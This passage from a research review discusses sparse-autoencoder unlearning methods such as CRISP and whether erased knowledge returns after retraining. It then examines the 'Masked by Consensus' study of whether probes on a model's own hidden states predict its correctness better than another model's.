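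It is also unclear how much the selection of features contributes. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a method similar to CRISP on LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text. They used LoRA to suppress 64 selected SAE directions per layer and compared this with suppressing 64 random ones. At one strength, the selected directions lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy from 43.0% to 26.8%, while the random ones lowered it only to 32.4%. But the selected directions also did more damage to general knowledge, and across all strengths they had no clear advantage. Both models gave empty answers to about 90% of cybersecurity prompts, so their low accuracy is weak evidence of what they had forgotten. CRISP uses different losses and a different kind of model, and its fluency ratings rule out a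 collapse on that scale. However, its published experiments have no control with random features, which would be easy to add.

### Suppression or deletion

"Persistent" in CRISP's title means that the method changes the model's weights, not that the knowledge cannot be recovered. Ashuach and colleagues promise "permanent removal" on the project page, but in the paper they do not guarantee complete removal and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

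Suslik and colleagues have since done some of that work. After erasing a concept they trained the model briefly on a few paragraphs about it, and then repeated the multiple-choice questions. These are the average accuracies for CRISP over the 18 concepts:

| | Before erasure | After CRISP | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 36.9% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 73.3% | 32.9% | 55% |

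Llama regained about four-fifths of the accuracy it had lost, and Gemma a little over half. After RMU, accuracy returned to 70% on Llama, somewhat lower than after CRISP, and to 56% on Gemma, about the same as after CRISP. Suslik and colleagues attribute the recovery to the embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token, because CRISP and RMU leave them unchanged. When they also edited the embeddings of between a few dozen and 174 tokens per concept, accuracy after CRISP and retraining reached only 52% on Llama and 42% on Gemma.

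Models may recover less of their accuracy after PISCES than after methods that rely on training. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a similar test but removed any text that contained the answers. Llama recovered to 65% of its original accuracy after PISCES, 93% after RMU and 103% after ELM. No published test compares PISCES and CRISP on equal terms. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PISCES, left PISCES out of their main comparison because it mainly stops a model from writing answers and does poorly on multiple choice.

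That difference between writing an answer and recognising one matters for SAE methods generally. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) reports that suppressing a single feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension intact, and concludes that such interventions change a model's output without changing its knowledge. The experiment did not test CRISP, which does seem to go further, since accuracy near 25% on multiple choice means that the model mostly fails to recognise the right answer too. But Suslik and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama after CRISP. The model wrote the correct answer to only 4.8% of questions about the erased concept, but picked it out of four options 36.9% of the time, above the 25% expected from guessing.

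Researchers disagree about what counts as deletion. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, call it deletion only if the information is gone from every layer, and suppression if it remains inside the model but no longer reaches the output. They tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers, not language models, by copying SAE feature values from the original model into the edited one and amplifying them. Most of the methods failed. Retraining the classifier without the unwanted images also failed, with the test restoring up to 99.6% accuracy, because the features came from an earlier stage of training. The test may also be too strict, because copying in the missing features partly restores the information it is meant to detect.

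Ashuach is also third author of a fourth paper, on this question, that is not among the three on the personal website: *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for a way to detect suppressed knowledge without attacking the model. They ask the model a question about, say, Harry Potter, then ask it again with the identifying details removed, and subtract one hidden state from the other. Across many questions, these differences should point the same way if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

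In ten models the differences were much more scattered for invented authors than for Harry Potter. The Harry Potter questions share one subject while the others concern several authors, which could cause the scatter by itself and weakens this evidence. A more useful result is that, after unlearning, the more scattered the differences were, the less knowledge returned when the researchers put related material in the prompt. The rank correlation was moderate, at −0.51 over about 45 cases, and its direction changed with the type of attack. Peleg and colleagues cite CRISP but tested five other methods, including RMU.

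Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, respond to the same weakness by leaving the model's weights unchanged. Their system, ARIA, passes SAE features to a small detector, and the model answers "I don't know" when the detector identifies a forbidden subject. They report that ARIA balances forgetting and retention better than RMU and three other training methods, but they did not compare it with CRISP. Like steering, ARIA only protects a model whose weights stay private. If people can download the model, CRISP at least makes an attacker do some retraining.

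## The 2026 study of whether models have private knowledge of their own correctness

Ashuach and Belinkov wrote "Masked by Consensus" with three IBM researchers. Unlike REVS and CRISP, the study does not modify the models. It tests whether a model's hidden state, after it has processed a question but before it begins to answer, predicts whether its answer will be right. It also tests whether this state predicts the model's correctness better than the hidden state of another model given the same question.

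The comparison with another model matters because some questions are hard for almost every model. A model will probably get a question about an obscure footballer wrong, and any model's hidden state will show that the question is about one. Ashuach and colleagues are looking for information about a model's chances of answering correctly that is present in its own hidden states but not in those of other models. They call this privileged knowledge, after the philosophical idea that people have special access to their own minds.

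### Probes and AUC

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The main probe in the study is a logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the question and p is the estimated probability that the answer will be right. Training sets w and b using questions for which the researchers already know whether the model succeeded.

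The researchers score each probe by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to a randomly chosen one that it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions that the model gets right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. There are four ways to pair a question from the first group with one from the second, and the first group's question scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

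### Earlier findings

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found some evidence for private knowledge. They used trivia questions to train probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the probes on other subjects. On the birth years of notable people, the probes beat the best alternative by 10 to 22 AUC points. The alternatives included classifiers given only an embedding of the question, a list of numbers representing its meaning. On the trivia questions, an embedding classifier did slightly better than the probes, and no method worked well on school mathematics problems. However, an embedding is a fairly weak baseline compared with another language model, which has its own store of facts.

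Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did use another language model for comparison, and found no advantage for a model predicting its own correctness. They trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer questions from the MMLU benchmark correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers they were judging, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own and Llama's, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

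Other researchers have questioned what the probes detect. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) predicted which questions Llama-3-8B would get right using a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, too few to hold many facts. The encoder reached an AUC of 0.67 on one set of questions and 0.83 on another, compared with 0.77 and 0.89 for probes on Llama's hidden states. Most of the probes' success could therefore come from the topic and format of the question.

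Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states show whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, so a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". For Llama, existing detection methods separated such errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors where the model had no strong association to draw on.

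### How shared successes can hide private knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues think comparisons between models may have missed private knowledge. They train two kinds of probe to predict the same target model's correctness. A self-probe reads the target's own hidden states, and an external probe reads another model's. The "premium gap" is the self-probe's AUC minus that of the best external probe.

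Private knowledge is difficult to test for because any two models in the study are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If an external model's hidden state can be used to predict whether that model will answer correctly, it can also be used to predict the target model's success well.

If models A and B answer the same 100 questions, both might be right on 50, both wrong on 30, only A right on 10 and only B right on the other 10. A probe that reads from B's hidden state exactly whether B will be right, and uses this as its prediction for A, would have an AUC of 0.79 for A, although it has no information specific to A. A self-probe could contain plenty of private information about A and still do no better.

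To correct for this, the researchers compare the probes only on questions where exactly one of the two models is right, which they call the disagreement subset. In the example, these are the last 20 questions. B is right on them exactly when A is wrong, so the external probe's AUC drops from 0.79 to 0.

The probes still train on all kinds of questions, and only the test is restricted to the disagreement subset. If the researchers retrained the probes on that subset, an external probe would learn to reverse its prediction. It could predict that A would succeed whenever B was about to fail, and its AUC in the example would be 1.

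### Models and questions

The three target models are Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each also serves as an external model for the other two, and an 8-billion-parameter embedding model provides a further comparison. The factual questions come from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA normally comes with documents, but the researchers left these out so the models had to rely on memory. The mathematical problems come from MATH and GSM1K.

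The researchers probed every fifth layer and averaged the AUC over layers. They used tenfold cross-validation, dividing the questions into ten parts, training a probe on nine and scoring the tenth, then repeating this until every part had been scored. Repeating the experiments with a small neural network instead of logistic regression gave similar results.

The disagreement subsets contain about 800 to 2,300 questions for each pair of models on the factual datasets, and 2,500 to 3,000 on MATH. GSM1K has only 142 to 216, so its results are much less certain.

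### Results

The full sets of questions showed no consistent premium gap. Gemma's self-probe had a small lead on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for predicting the other models' correctness, which suggests that they are more informative in general.

On the disagreement subsets, the self-probe did better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. It had no such advantage in mathematics.

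Ashuach and colleagues give the size of the factual gap as about 5%. This is not five AUC points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score,

(self-probe AUC − external AUC) / (1 − external AUC)

so the actual differences are smaller. The table below comes from a second analysis, which added the larger Qwen-3-32B both as a target and as an external model. It gives the difference in AUC on the disagreement subset, with the share of the remaining distance in brackets. A dagger marks the statistically significant differences.

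| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 (5.1%) | +0.034 (6.8%) † | +0.025 (4.8%) † | −0.010 (−3.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 (6.4%) † | +0.018 (3.5%) † | +0.020 (4.2%) † | −0.011 (−1.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 (3.2%) | +0.015 (3.4%) † | +0.015 (3.4%) † | −0.004 (−0.9%) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 (−0.1%) | +0.022 (4.1%) † | +0.015 (3.2%) † | −0.009 (−2.0%) |

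The results on TriviaQA and HotpotQA still hold when the larger model is included. The results on Mintaka are weaker, since only Llama shows a significant gain and Qwen-3-32B shows no gain.

The published table leaves out the AUCs, but one can estimate them. Dividing the difference between the two probes by the percentage gives the external probe's distance from a perfect score. For Gemma, on the TriviaQA questions where the private information shows up, that distance is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50. The external probe's AUC was therefore about 0.50, the same as guessing, and the self-probe's was only slightly better, at about 0.53. The same calculation for the full set of TriviaQA questions gives about 0.73 for the external probe and 0.75 for the self-probe.

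Averaging over layers hides some of the effect. At the best layer, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA rises to 0.081, which implies a self-probe AUC of about 0.56.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the finding could help detect false answers and monitor models. But a monitor has to work on all questions, since nobody knows in advance which ones only one of two models will get right. On the full question sets, a self-probe was usually no better than an external one. Its practical advantage may simply be that it doesn't require running a second model.

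### Are the disagreement subsets fair to external probes?

In the example above, the external probe's AUC fell to 0 although B's hidden state was as informative as before. External probes score lower on this test when they track their own model's success, so a gap can appear because the external probe does badly rather than because the self-probe does well. This appears to have happened for Qwen-3-32B on TriviaQA, where the figures imply an AUC of about 0.46 for the external probe, which is worse than guessing, and about 0.49 for the self-probe.

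In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that the questions in the subset are harder, which alone might favour self-probes. They reply that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the external probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. This is a reasonable answer about difficulty, but it doesn't address the penalty, which would also make the external probes fall further.

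Still, the penalty can't easily explain the whole finding. It arises only if B's hidden state contains more information about B's success than about A's, which is itself a kind of model-specific information about correctness. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence. A cleaner test would use a third model, C, to predict A's success on questions that only one of A and B answers correctly, since C's own successes would play no part in choosing those questions.

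### Where the difference comes from

The factual gap is close to zero in the early layers. It becomes reliably positive at about layers 10 to 15, a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues link this to memory retrieval, since each model has learned a somewhat different set of facts and earlier work places much of the recall in the middle layers. This seems plausible, but the penalty on external probes would probably grow at the same depth, as the external model retrieves its own facts.

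Much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the subject. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, written as "This text discusses" followed by a list, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states. The new probes recovered 54% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA.

For mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success depends on the structure of the problem, which is available to every model. The GSM1K results fit this explanation well, because the probes did no better than chance when only names and nouns were left. The MATH results fit it less well, since the probes kept 76% of their advantage there, perhaps because words like "eigenvalue" indicate a hard topic.

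Timing may also matter, because a probe that reads only the question can't detect a mistake made halfway through the working, and the models had up to 2,048 tokens for a mathematical answer but at most 32 for a factual one. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a model during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting more than the puzzle's difficulty. But a separate language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which suggests the information was not private.

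### Limits and later work

The study covers mostly small models and only two kinds of task, leaving out programming and common-sense reasoning. It compares the self-probe with other models' hidden states, but not with the probabilities that the target model assigns to its own answers, which are often easier to obtain than hidden states. Belinkov's earlier work suggests that these probabilities miss much of what a model knows. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Ben David, Ofek, Belinkov and colleagues found an average gap of 40% between the factual knowledge models hold internally and what they express.

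Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a much smaller difference on a logic task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* A small Qwen model answered "yes" every time when asked whether a conclusion followed, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. The relative scores it gave to "yes" and "no" did, with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe on its hidden states. A probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.99. This result agrees with the absence of private knowledge in mathematics, although Phi-3.5 is about six times larger and may be better at logic.

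Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, cites "Masked by Consensus" as evidence that disagreement between models can reveal private information, but questions what correctness probes measure. Lu had four models answer questions and judge their own answers, then examined cases where a model confidently misjudged itself. Probes trained on correctness often gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model had endorsed than to right answers that it had rejected. A self-probe might therefore be measuring the model's confidence, which could be private without being accurate. Because Lu used hidden states from the end of the answer, the result may not apply to probes that use only the question.

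Tests in which models predict their own behaviour have also given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model predicts its own behaviour no better than another model with the same training data can predict it, and suggests that such advantages may be fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

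Even a clear premium gap would not show that models can introspect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) argue that introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. They point out that a classifier can read a text's sentiment from hidden states, and nobody takes this as proof that the model is examining its own representations. A correctness probe is likewise an outside tool, and the model may not use what the probe detects.

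Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They propose shifting the hidden state along the direction the probe found and checking whether the model's accuracy changes. Kirin tried something similar on the logic puzzles, and it did not improve the model's answers.
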